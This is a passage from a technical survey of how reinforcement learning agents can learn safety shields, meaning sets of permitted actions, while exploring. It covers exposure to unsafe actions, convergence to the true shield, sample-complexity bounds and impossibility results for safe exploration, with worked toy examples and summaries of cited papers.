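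| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The agent starts in a safe seed | The first action may already be dangerous |
| The agent can move freely within the seed | It may get stuck before it has practised enough |
| The learner knows p_min | No finite number of visits settles the next states of a pair outside the seed |
| The target contains only pairs with a safe way back | The learner would have to examine every route out of every safe island to know which ones the agent may enter |
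| The agent can reach every pair in the target safely | The target includes pairs that no safe agent could ever try |
| Travel between certified states doesn't take too long | The agent may need exponentially many steps to practise and come back |
| Every safe pair at the edge of the certified set has a way back made of pairs with close analogues inside the set | Expansion stops early, and ASE may label a safe pair unsafe |

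(To illustrate slow travel, Roderick and colleagues say that an even random walk along a line takes exponentially many steps. In fact it takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the length. The time becomes exponential when the walk drifts backwards.)

The last assumption in the table must hold for every safe set the learner might have during learning. In effect, this means that the expansion closure of the seed contains the whole target. Turchetta and colleagues need no such assumption because they define their target as the closure, so they measure success only against what the link can reach. Neither paper shows that a link will usually be strong enough to reach every safe pair.

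### The learners with and without certificates

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in two simulated environments. The first was a grid where the agent had to jump between five islands surrounded by dangerous states. Two state-action pairs were analogous if they involved the same action in nearby states. The second was a platform game with surfaces of sand, ice and concrete, where a bad jump could make failure unavoidable some time before the agent landed. There, analogous pairs had the same action and type of surface and differed only in horizontal position.

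They compared four learners that took only certified pairs with three standard ones that had no such restriction. All seven could use the analogies. The four safe learners were ASE, a version of ASE that expanded in every direction, and restricted versions of R-max and ε-greedy, a method that occasionally acts at random. None of them reached an unsafe state in either environment. The unrestricted learners reached the following numbers on average:

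| Learner | Unsafe states reached in the grid | Unsafe states reached in the platform game |
|---|---|---|
| Interval estimation | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |

Among the safe learners, ASE took by far the fewest suboptimal steps before it converged. In the platform game, it explored only the part of the starting platform relevant to the next jump, while safe R-max explored all of it. In the grid, the gap between interval estimation and R-max suggests that exploring only towards the goal already avoids many dangers, but it didn't eliminate them. The analogies were correct by design in both environments, so the experiments don't show what happens when a designer gets one slightly wrong.

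### Getting home with some risk

Moldovan and Abbeel allow some risk, requiring only a high enough chance that the agent can get home. Their belief about the dynamics can include correlated uncertainties, so evidence about one state-action pair can inform another. For example, learning that one patch of ground is passable can make the agent more confident about similar patches.

They show that a list of safe state-action pairs can't express this kind of safety. In their counterexample, two policies begin with the same action in the same state, but one has at least an 80 percent chance of getting home and the other is certain to end up in a dead end. Whether that first action is safe depends on what the agent does next. A shield that only allows or blocks pairs would have to block the safe policy or permit the unsafe one, similar to the fork with two rooms.

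Moldovan and Abbeel also prove that deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is likely to exist. They therefore replace the requirement with a stricter one that a program can check efficiently. It uses the average transition probabilities under the agent's belief and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

penalty = Σ E[ max(0, average probability of s′ − true probability of s′) ]

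Suppose an action always leads to the same place, but the agent considers two places equally likely. Each place has an average probability of 0.5, and the penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A return route that relies on this action loses 50 percentage points of its guaranteed probability, so it fails an 80 percent requirement even if both places are harmless. Once the agent knows where the action leads, the penalty is zero.

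The stricter test thus approaches the original one as uncertainty disappears, but Moldovan and Abbeel don't prove that a safe agent will ever collect the necessary data. Their method worked on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. It has to solve a planning problem after every step, so Turchetta and colleagues separated the safety values from where the agent can travel.

### Stopping before the set is complete

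SafeMDP keeps expanding its certified set even if no state outside it is worth reaching. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) add an unknown reward to the same setting and keep two sets of states. The pessimistic set contains the states certified as safe using the lower ends of the intervals. The optimistic set uses the upper ends and contains every state that might still be safe. The agent enters only states in the pessimistic set.

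Wachi and Sui's learner first expands the pessimistic set and then maximises reward inside it. They prove the same result as for SafeMDP, that the certified set ends up between the closure at ε and the closure at 0. Their bound has an extra factor for the agent's travel time across the environment, because they count steps and not only measurements.

The learner uses the optimistic set to decide when it can stop expanding the certified set early. It assumes that every state in the optimistic set is safe, and gives uncertified states their highest plausible reward and certified states their lowest. If the best policy under these assumptions still stays among the certified states, further expansion can't improve the reward by much, so the learner stops. Wachi and Sui prove that this preserves near-optimal reward. A faster variant reduces the value of an uncertified state according to how likely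 it is to be unsafe, but it lacks this guarantee.

Early stopping, by design, leaves the shield less permissive than the closure. Even without early stopping, the pessimistic and optimistic sets need not become equal. On the line with L = 1, position 4 can stay in the optimistic set because it is safe, but the pessimistic set never includes it. A learner that stops only when the two sets are equal might therefore never stop.

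### Envelopes that widen with measurement

A physical formula with a few unknown numbers provides a stronger link, because the same numbers apply in every state. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let an expert write such a formula and use a theorem prover to show that a shield based on it is safe. The shield depends on bounds for the unknown numbers and becomes more permissive as measurements tighten those bounds.

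In one of their examples, a train has to stop before a given point. A commanded acceleration u produces a real acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command and v is the speed, the guaranteed stopping distance is

v² / (2 · (lowest θ · B − highest φ))

Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. If the learner knows only that θ is at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.1, the shield must allow 333 metres for braking. Measurements during gentle driving might show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.05, which reduces the distance to 235 metres. The shield then lets the train go closer to the stopping point at full speed than it ever has, even though no emergency stop has been tested.

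The unknown can also be a whole function, such as the slope of the track. In that case, Feng and colleagues assume a limit on how quickly the slope changes and extend each measurement to nearby positions, as SafeMDP does.

They prove that the shielded system stays safe with a chosen probability, but not that the shield converges to the true one. Each statistical update uses part of a fixed error budget, and once the budget is gone, the bounds and the shield stop changing. A learner could avoid this by spreading the budget over ever larger batches of measurements, as with repeated checks. Even with exact values for θ and φ, the shield would be only as permissive as the formula the expert had proved safe.

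In their experiments, the gain in reward was large. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Shield with fixed bounds | Shield with adaptive bounds | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Train on varied tracks, two settings | 5.8 and 5.8 | 9.1 and 9.1 | 10.0 and 9.5 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | −5.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

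The shielded agents never crashed, while the unshielded ones averaged between 94 and 987 crashes during training, depending on the task. The robot couldn't learn to cross the river with fixed bounds, because the shield couldn't account for the bridge even after the robot had seen it.

### Learned dynamics with a recovery policy

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use a Gaussian process to learn the dynamics themselves. The designer supplies a simple backup controller instead of a list of safe pairs, along with a region that the system never leaves under that controller. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup controller then took over for N steps. It allows the action if the predicted range of outcomes stays within the safety limits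 and ends inside the backup region. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

Data from safe trajectories narrow the predictions for similar states and actions, so the shield can allow actions that the agent has never tried. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, assuming that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate and that the predicted outcomes are roughly normally distributed. Feng and colleagues object to Gaussian-process methods in general because such assumptions are hard to test by experiment. In Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, not all of these assumptions held at first. The agent violated the safety limits early in training, before the model had enough data, but later stopped.

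Goodall and Belardinelli don't prove convergence to the true shield either, and their method targets a different one. Even with a perfect model, their shield would block an action if the supplied backup controller couldn't recover from it within N steps, although a better controller might. The gap between the two shields was widest for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The backup controller could keep the robot upright, but the designers could verify it only for a small region of states. The shield overrode the agent at every step, so the robot stayed safe throughout, but the learned policy never controlled it.

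## What does it cost to try actions that are not yet certified?

If nothing links an untried state-action pair to the pairs the learner knows, the learner can find out whether it is safe only by trying it. Some of the pairs it tries will be unsafe. Exposure is the number of times the learner tries a pair that is actually unsafe, whether or not harm follows. Careful bookkeeping can keep exposure small, but a learner that starts with no knowledge can't be sure of reaching the true shield without some exposure.

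### Starting from a shield that allows everything

With a limit of zero, an optimistic shield starts by allowing every pair, as Tappler and colleagues do, and removes those that the data show to be unsafe.

Suppose the learner records every next state it sees, assumes there are no others, and runs the deletion procedure for the safe region on that record. Call the result U and the true shield T.

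1. U contains every pair in T. Pairs in T lead only to states where T allows some action, and the recorded next states are a subset of the real ones.
2. Deletion removes a pair only if the learner has seen it lead to Bad, or to a state whose actions have all been removed.
3. U therefore equals T exactly when the record contains such a transition for every unsafe pair. The learner must have taken each unsafe pair at least once.

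For the learned shield to match the most permissive one on reachable states, the learner has to remove only the unsafe state-action pairs in states that a safe agent can reach. If one of these pairs leads to a trap, the learner must also try every action in the trap to prove there is no way out.

A pessimistic shield needs data on every reachable safe pair and none on unsafe ones, and an optimistic shield needs the reverse. In the toy example, the optimistic learner never has to go north, and its shield equals the true one after a single fall. The first fall takes ten jumps on average, so the average exposure is ten.

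In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) reduce this to one visit per unsafe pair by assuming that the agent learns at once whether the pair it has just taken was catastrophic. In the toy example, the agent would then learn that jumping is unsafe from its first jump, even if it landed safely at Home. They admit that the assumption is strong, since the fatal action may come long before the crash. A simulator run backwards could find that action, or human investigators could, as they do after aviation accidents.

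Shperberg and colleagues' shield is a table of catastrophic pairs that several agents can share. Fifty agents learning separately would take each catastrophic pair up to 50 times in total, but only once if they acted in turn and shared the table. The table never blocks a safe pair. They also consider replacing it with a more compact data structure or a trained classifier. Either could block safe pairs, and the classifier could also let an agent repeat a mistake.

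### The barrier learner

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, work out how long the optimistic route takes when harm is random and may come late. After each step, their learner receives a damage signal d, which is 1 if the step caused damage and 0 otherwise. For each pair it stores a barrier value B, which is 0 if the pair is still allowed and minus infinity if the learner has ruled it out. All values start at 0. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the learner applies the update

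B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The middle term is 0 after a harmless step and minus infinity after damage. The last term is minus infinity only if the learner has already ruled out every action in s′. A single minus infinity makes the whole sum minus infinity, so a pair that the learner has ruled out never comes back.

The starting value matters because setting every barrier to minus infinity would also satisfy the equation behind the update. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and Mallada, 2024) deals with a similar false solution in deterministic systems by giving the learner data already known to be safe.

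At each step, the 2021 learner picks a pair at random from those still at 0 and samples one transition. It never rules out a safe pair. The expected number of samples before it has ruled out every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) · |S||A| / ρ · log(|S||A| + 1)

Here |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs, ρ is the minimum transition probability, and L is the lag, the longest delay before damage can show. Castellano and colleagues sort the states where harm is unavoidable into layers and define L as the number of layers. In the first layer every action can cause damage immediately, in the second every action can lead to the first, and so on.

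With 400 pairs, ρ = 0.05 and L = 10, the bound is 11 · 8,000 · 5.99, or about 527,000 samples. Finding every unsafe pair with 95 percent confidence raises the bound to 2.1 million. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) presented an earlier version of the method with the same kind of update but no such bound.

Castellano and colleagues call their bound loose. With the same access to any pair, the count rule needs only 234 visits to each of the 400 pairs, or 93,600 samples, to find every support with 95 percent confidence. Part of the difference arises because the barrier learner doesn't record where actions lead. Suppose Corridor had no west action. The learner would go east and jump an average of ten times each before a fall ruled out jump. It would then have to go east once more to discover that Corridor was now a dead end, whereas a learner that had recorded where east leads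 could rule out east immediately.

The 2021 paper uses the same formula to bound exposure, because exposure can't exceed the number of samples. This also overstates the exposure. In the toy example, the learner needs 60 samples on average, of which only ten are jumps. More generally, a pair that can cause damage directly needs at most 1/ρ visits on average. If 100 of the 400 pairs could cause damage directly and the rest were safe, the expected exposure would be at most 2,000.

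The barrier learner may query any pair at any time, as with a simulator that can start anywhere, but a real agent that always starts at Home has to travel to each pair, which takes extra time and may involve further unsafe steps. The learner also can't detect when it has finished. It can stop with a stated confidence only if it is given p_min and waits until every surviving pair has reached a count threshold.

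In a simulation, Castellano and colleagues taught the barrier to a robot moving around an obstacle in a five-by-five-metre square. They divided positions, headings and actions into 28,224 state-action pairs and ran two million episodes from random starting points. They then gave the robot a goal, which it reached with the barrier in all 100 test runs at each reported stage of training. A standard learner reached it in only 49 of 100 runs after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. The comparison leaves out the two million episodes spent learning the barrier, which are worthwhile only if the robot goes on to learn several tasks in the same room. The robot with the barrier also kept further away from the obstacle, probably because one collision in a grid cell ruled out the same action throughout that cell.

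### When some risk is acceptable

With a positive limit, one accident no longer proves that an action is unsafe. Castellano and colleagues study this case for single actions without later consequences, using a sequential test. The designer chooses a limit μ, a slack ε and an error chance α. After N tries with k accidents, the learner computes

Λ = k · ln( μ / (μ − ε) ) + (N − k) · ln( (1 − μ) / (1 − μ + ε) )

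and removes the action once Λ reaches ln(1/α). Each accident raises Λ and each harmless try lowers it a little.

The test eventually removes every action whose risk exceeds μ. The probability that it ever removes an action whose risk is at most μ − ε is at most α. Neither guarantee covers actions whose risk is above μ − ε but no more than μ.

For an unsafe action, the average number of tries is at most

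( ln(1/α) + ln( μ / (μ − ε) ) ) / ( μ · ln( μ / (μ − ε) ) + (1 − μ) · ln( (1 − μ) / (1 − μ + ε) ) )

(The published bound is slightly lower because its proof treats the last try as an average one, although the test can stop only on an accident.) With a limit of 20 percent, a slack of 10 points and α = 0.05, this comes to about 83 tries. Jump, with its risk of 10 percent, then survives the test with at least 95 percent probability. Halving the slack to 5 points raises the bound to about 363 tries.

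Castellano and colleagues simulated 1,000 actions with risks spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent and a risk limit of 10 percent. Larger values of α and ε reduced exposure but made the test remove more safe actions. The test never restores an action it has removed, so the learned set may lack some safe actions even with unlimited data.

Accidents can be frequent even when exposure is low. Under a 20 percent limit, jump counts as safe, so trying it adds nothing to exposure. But a pessimistic shield needs roughly 185 jumps before it allows the action, and about 18 of those jumps end in Bad.

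When the limit applies to the whole episode, the agent can also experiment by using some of the permitted risk on untried actions. Suppose the limit is 20 percent and waiting at Home is known to carry no risk. The agent can go north in a randomly chosen fifth of episodes and stay within the limit even if north always leads to Bad. Reaching 44 visits then takes about 220 episodes, or about 4,400 if the limit is 1 percent.

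Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that this kind of exploration can work. Their limit τ applies to the expected total cost of an episode, and the agent starts with a policy whose cost c⁰ is known to be strictly below it. The agent follows that policy until its data are good enough, then chooses among all randomised policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. With high probability, no policy it uses exceeds the limit, and the reward lost over K episodes grows only in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors. The loss grows as 1/(τ − c⁰), so a smaller margin makes learning slower, and a limit of zero leaves no margin.

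When no safe policy is known, Liu and colleagues guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant, regardless of the number of episodes. Episodes below the limit offset episodes above it in this total, so the guarantee doesn't cap the number of unsafe episodes. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines violations to an initial estimation phase, after which every policy is safe with high probability.

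### Random moves outside a pessimistic shield

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent bypass their pessimistic shield at 5 percent of steps and choose randomly from all actions. With resets, the agent then has at least some fixed chance of visiting each reachable state-action pair in every episode, which restores the condition for convergence. But the agent also keeps repeating pairs that it has already proved unsafe.

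Suppose the limit in the toy example is zero, the threshold is 44 visits, and the seed contains east, west and waiting at Home. The agent makes one decision at Home and one in Corridor per episode, and 5 percent of its decisions are random. The downside of learning about north depends on which actions the agent can choose at random.

| Random moves drawn from | Episodes until north is known | Total jumps in the long run |
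|---|---|---|
| Allowed pairs only | never | 0 |
| All actions | about 2,640 | unlimited, 25 per 1,000 episodes |
| Pairs with fewer than 44 visits | about 880 | 44 |
| Pairs not yet proved unsafe | about 2,640 | 10 on average |

If the agent tries uncertified actions only when it has taken them fewer than m times in the current state, it takes each unsafe state-action pair at most m times. With 100 unsafe pairs and m = 234, the total can't exceed 23,400. This limit holds only if the episode ends whenever the agent reaches a state where no action is certified and all have been tried at least m times. Otherwise the agent might keep taking unsafe actions inside a trap.

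This rule can also stop learning too early. If the seed contains only waiting at Home, the agent can go east only by a random move. On each trip to Corridor it takes one action, either west or jump. After 44 trips, east is known, but if any trip ended with a jump, west has at most 43 visits. The shield still blocks east because Corridor has no certified action, and random moves no longer include east because it has reached the threshold. The agent never returns to Corridor, so east and west stay blocked forever.

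The learner can avoid the problem by excluding only pairs it has proved unsafe. The agent can then keep going east until west is known. If the agent keeps making random moves at a constant rate, every pair that stays open and reachable gets its 44 visits. Exposure has no fixed maximum under this rule, but its average is finite, as it is for the barrier learner.

Making random moves rarer over time doesn't replace this kind of selection. Suppose the agent makes random moves at a rate of 1/k in episode k, drawing from all actions. After a million episodes it has jumped about seven times, compared with 25,000 times at a constant 5 percent rate. But it has gone north only about five times, and it would need around 10⁵⁷ episodes to go north an expected 44 times.

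If random moves treat all actions alike, any rate that keeps the agent visiting a state's safe pairs also keeps it visiting the unsafe ones. A rate of 1/k² limits exposure to unsafe pairs but may leave safe pairs short of the threshold. Once random moves exclude pairs proven unsafe, a constant rate no longer causes unlimited exposure. Discovering that Jump is dangerous takes ten tries on average at any rate that keeps producing tries. The rate affects only how soon those tries happen.

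### When one failure is final

Finite exposure is acceptable if accidents do little harm, as in a simulator or when a robot only gets scratched. The learner goes through this exposure once and can reuse the shield for later tasks in the same environment. But if a pair's only danger is direct damage, the learner can prove it unsafe only by having an accident. With 100 such pairs, an optimistic learner needs at least 100 accidents. If the first accident destroys the only agent, the learner gains nothing from the proof.

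Moldovan and Abbeel note that most physical systems would break before completing any reasonable amount of exploration. A count threshold doesn't help much, since trying jump 44 times carries a 99 percent chance of at least one fall.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a harsher result for agents in a single unbroken run. They consider agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally, from wherever they find themselves, in every environment that a computer could simulate. If the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, then with probability one such an agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. The proof has two steps:

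1. If the agent tried some course of action only finitely often, it would ignore the possibility that one more try leads to maximal reward forever. An environment where this is true could look the same up to that point. So the agent must try everything infinitely often.
2. If destruction stays within reach, one of those courses of action has at least some fixed chance of causing it. Infinitely many tries make it certain.

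The theorem covers far more environments than finite MDPs with fixed probabilities. In those MDPs, a finite number of visits can be enough, so a shield learner with a count threshold is not, in general, certain to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent may reasonably stop exploring when the risk outweighs the possible gain, even though it then gives up the guarantee of eventually acting optimally. For a shield, stopping means leaving some safe pairs blocked.

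An agent can also avoid dangerous trials by asking someone who knows the environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call learning hopeless if the agent can only try actions directly, because any untried action "could lead to paradise or disaster". Their agent can ask a mentor, who shows what to do in the current situation. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and advice carries over between similar situations, the agent's total chance of catastrophe can approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that also have to maximise reward.

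Both results compare the agent with its mentor, not with the true shield. If the mentor never goes north, the agent can match the mentor without learning that north is safe. A mentor helps a shield converge only by demonstrating safe pairs that the learner couldn't otherwise certify.

### Why the three aims conflict

When the limit is zero, a learner that has no prior knowledge and avoids all exposure cannot be guaranteed to converge to the true shield on reachable states. The argument applies to both optimistic and pessimistic learners.

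A learner that converges with probability one in every environment must also, with probability one, take at least once each unsafe pair x in a state that a safe agent can reach. For any such x, there is a twin environment that is identical except that x always leads back to the state where the agent took it, so x is safe there. Until the learner takes x, both environments produce the same histories with the same probabilities. If the learner had some chance of never taking x in the first environment, it would have the same chance in the twin, and it would end up with the same shields. But the final shield must block x in the first environment and allow it in the twin, so the learner could not converge with probability one in both.

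Knowing p_min doesn't help, because the changed transition in the twin has probability 1. A seed of other pairs doesn't help either, because it gives no information about x. Knowing the graph helps, because the two environments have different graphs. So does a link between x and pairs the agent can try safely.

Giving up one aim makes the other two compatible in two cases out of three:

- **No prior knowledge and full convergence** are compatible if the designer accepts exposure. With resets, the expected exposure can be finite.
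- **No exposure and full convergence** are compatible if the learner has enough prior knowledge. It needs either the graph or a seed and a similarity assumption strong enough to certify every reachable safe pair.
- **No prior knowledge and no exposure** are incompatible for any agent that has to act, even without convergence, because its first action may already be unsafe. A safe seed removes that danger, but without further knowledge the shield can never grow beyond the seed.

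## How fast does the learned shield approach the true one?

Where a learned shield can converge, the time it takes depends on how many visits the learner needs to each state-action pair and how long the agent takes to make them. If each episode has a probability ρ of including a visit to the rarest pair that matters, and the learner needs m visits to it, then roughly

episodes needed ≈ m / ρ

When the limit is zero, m is often a few hundred and most of the delay comes from a small ρ, but m alone can reach the millions when the limit is positive.

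### Visits needed for a limit over h steps

Take the shield that judges each state separately and allows a pair if its risk of reaching Bad within h steps is within the limit. Call the distance between a pair's true risk and the limit its gap. The learned shield allows the same actions as the true one as soon as its error in every pair's risk is below the smallest gap. The number of visits this takes follows in four steps:

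1. Let ε be the most by which the learner's model can misjudge the probability of any set of next states, for any pair. (This is the total variation distance between the two distributions.)
2. Run the model and the real environment side by side under the same policy, giving them the same outcome whenever their probabilities overlap. At each step they part ways with probability at most ε. They are still together after h steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^h, so their risks differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^h, which is never more than hε.
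3. This holds for every policy, so it also holds for the safest one, which the shield's test uses.
4. If hε is smaller than the smallest gap g, every learned risk falls on the same side of the limit as the true risk, and the two shields allow the same pairs.

For a pair with two possible next states, the true probability and the worst consistent one both lie within a margin w of the estimate, so they differ by at most 2w. The learner therefore needs w = g/(2h). Putting this into the Hoeffding threshold gives

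m = 2 · h² · ln(2/d) / g²

where d is the error chance per transition. Suppose there are 800 such pairs, so that 1,600 transitions share a total error chance of 0.05 and d is 0.0000313.

| Look-ahead (h) | Smallest gap (g) | Visits per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.10 | 890,000 |
| 20 steps | 0.05 | 3.5 million |
| 20 steps | 0.01 | 89 million |
| 100 steps | 0.05 | 89 million |

Doubling the look-ahead or halving the gap quadruples the number of visits needed. That number grows without bound as the gap goes to zero, which fits the earlier finding that a pessimistic shield never allows a pair whose risk equals the limit.

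A pessimistic shield needs this accuracy only for the pairs it should eventually allow, because it already blocks those above the limit. Pairs with large gaps settle long before the pair with the smallest gap, so most of the shield can be correct while a few borderline actions are still wrongly blocked.

The designer rarely knows the smallest gap, but can detect convergence by computing a pessimistic and an optimistic shield from the same intervals. As long as the intervals contain the true values, the true shield allows everything the pessimistic one allows and nothing the optimistic one blocks. If the two agree, both equal the true shield. However, this check also needs data on pairs above the limit.

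### Why the worst case is loose

The linear growth of the error is not the main reason so many visits are needed. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the (1 − ε)^h bound on the overlap and shows that its consequences for reward can't be improved in general. Its example has one state that the agent never leaves in the real environment but leaves with a small probability at each step in the model. With h = 20 and a gap of 0.05, using this bound instead of hε saves only about 5 percent of the visits. The tighter bound matters more over long look-aheads, where hε can exceed 1 and become useless as a bound.

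The formula overestimates the number of visits needed mainly because it assumes that the model errs by the full amount at every step, always towards danger. In the toy example, the safest continuation after a successful jump is to wait at Home. A learner that is given the graph can rule out any risk from waiting, so only the jump adds error. Reaching a gap of 0.05 then takes about 8,900 visits, the formula's value for h = 1, whether the look-ahead covers 20 steps or 1,000.

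Hoeffding's margin is also wider than necessary when accidents are rare. Suppose the agent has to repeat one action for 20 steps, and the action ends in Bad 0.81 percent of the time. The total risk is 15 percent, which leaves a gap of 0.05 under a 20 percent limit. The shield can allow the action only once its upper bound on the risk per step is down to 1.11 percent. If the observed frequency matches the true one, this takes about 610,000 visits with Hoeffding's margin and about 20,000 with the Clopper-Pearson interval. So even where the errors build up over all 20 steps, a better interval can reduce the number of visits to less than a hundredth of the 3.5 million.

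Research on reward has achieved similar reductions. In *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Brunskill (2015) used Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance of outcomes, to improve on bounds that grew at least with the cube of the episode length. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes must grow at least polynomially with episode length, even if the total reward per episode never exceeds 1. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) disproved the conjecture with an algorithm for which the number grows only logarithmically.

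Safety fits their condition, since a designer can give a reward of 1 at the end of each episode that avoided Bad. But the bound grows with the fifth power of the number of states and the fourth power of the number of actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and an accuracy of 0.05, it is about 2 × 10¹⁶ episodes before constants and logarithms. It also guarantees only one good policy from the starting state, not a correct verdict on every state-action pair. The result shows that the h² factor can be avoided, but the bound is too large to be useful to a shield designer.

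### How much reward the learned shield costs

The budget shield has no smallest gap, because the agent divides a continuous amount of risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead bound the reward that an agent loses by obeying the learned shield. If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the best policy behind the learned shield earns at most 2B · f less than the best safe policy, where

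f = c / (c + r) + ηH / (κ + ηH)

The first fraction comes from inexact computation. For each state, the shield stores a certificate, which is an upper bound on the lowest risk the agent can guarantee under the worst consistent model. The certificate slack c is the largest amount by which a stored value exceeds the exact one, and r is how far the certified risk at the start is below the limit. With c = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the fraction is 0.17. More computing time reduces it without more data.

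The second fraction comes from the data and has three ingredients:

- **Model error (η)** is the largest total variation distance, over all pairs, between the true distribution and any distribution the intervals still permit.
- **Hitting time (H)** is an upper bound on the expected number of steps until the run either violates the safety rule or enters a region where it no longer can.
- **Safety margin (κ)** is the amount by which some policy beats the required safety level, even under the worst consistent model.

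The proof again runs two environments side by side. They part ways with probability at most η per step, and after about H steps nothing further can affect safety, so the model error changes the risk by at most ηH. A policy exactly at the true limit p may therefore appear to exceed it by ηH. To compensate, the agent tosses a weighted coin before each run and follows the extra-safe policy with probability q = ηH/(κ + ηH). Its worst-case risk is then

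(1 − q) · (p + ηH) + q · (p − κ) = p

So the second fraction is simply the share of runs that the agent gives up to caution.

Suppose the hitting time is 50, the margin is 0.05 and the certificate slack is zero. The last column below shows how many visits Hoeffding's margin would require for pairs with two next states, with d as before.

| Model error (η) | Factor (f) | Visits per pair |
|---|---|---|
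| 0.001 | 0.5 | 22 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 2.2 billion |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 220 billion |

Once ηH is well below κ, the loss shrinks in proportion to the model error, so halving the loss takes four times the data. Until then, the bound gives little information. With 20,000 samples per pair, the most Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew in their experiments, f would be about 0.97 for an evenly split pair under these assumed values. Yet the reward under their shields was close to that under a shield with the true model. The theorem proves that the loss goes to zero, but its bound is far too loose for a designer to use in deciding when to stop sampling.

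The hitting time can make matters much worse. If nothing better is available, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest

H = n / q_min^n

where n is the number of states times the number of conditions the safety rule has to remember, and q_min is a lower bound on the transition probabilities in any consistent model. The formula allows for a run that escapes only through n unlikely transitions in a row. The toy example has four states and a rule with two conditions (violated or not), so n is 8. With q_min = 0.1, the formula gives 800 million steps. In the real toy environment, the longest expected time is 20 steps, for an agent that goes east and jumps until it falls. A designer who can bound the hitting time from knowledge of the task should do so.

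If rewards lose value by a factor γ for each step of delay, a different bound avoids the hitting time. The agent follows the desired policy for T steps and then switches to the safest one it can prove. The second fraction becomes

γ^T + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ)

where Δ is the largest difference, over all states, between the lowest worst-case risk in the learned model and the lowest true risk. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.00001, κ = 0.05 and Δ = 0, the best choice of T is about 400, and the sum is about 0.09. But Δ covers risks at any time in the future, and it can stay close to 1 however small η becomes.

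### Without a time limit, a tiny leak is enough

Suppose that a learner in the toy example knows neither the graph nor p_min, and has waited at Home a million times without incident. With δ = 0.05, the Clopper-Pearson interval still permits a leak from Home to Bad of 3.7 in a million per step. What that means for an agent that keeps waiting depends on how far the shield looks ahead:

| Look-ahead | Worst-case risk of waiting |
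|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.007% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.4% |
| 100,000 steps | 31% |
| Forever | 100% |

Ten times more data would shrink the first three numbers and leave the last one unchanged. This is why the first bound of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues requires every consistent model to have the same graph as the real environment.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment where one policy stays safe with certainty, and a changed version in which two transition probabilities differ by some δ. However small δ is, every policy that is optimal in the changed version fails with certainty in the original, so planning with a nearly perfect model can produce the worst possible behaviour.

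No algorithm can learn to stay safe forever with a guarantee that depends only on the number of states and actions, the size of the safety rule, the accuracy and the confidence. The proof uses two environments that each offer two actions. In one environment the first action leaks with probability δ, and in the other the second action does. No policy is near-optimal in both, and if δ is small enough, any number of samples fixed in advance will probably miss the leak.

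Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, settle the question for the whole of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements such as "always avoid Bad" or "eventually reach the goal". They prove that an efficient guarantee of this kind exists only for objectives that a fixed number of steps can decide. "Avoid Bad for 20 steps" qualifies, but "always avoid Bad" doesn't. A simulator that can sample any pair on request makes no difference. If the decisive transition has probability p, and the learner may fail with probability at most δ, it needs at least

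N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 for p = 0.001 and 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing learning algorithms on such environments while lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of samples that the algorithms needed for a 90 percent chance of a good policy rose steeply as p fell.

These theorems don't rule out convergence in the limit. The barrier learner, for example, eventually removes every unsafe pair with probability one. But nobody can say in advance how many samples are enough, because that number depends on a probability the learner doesn't know.

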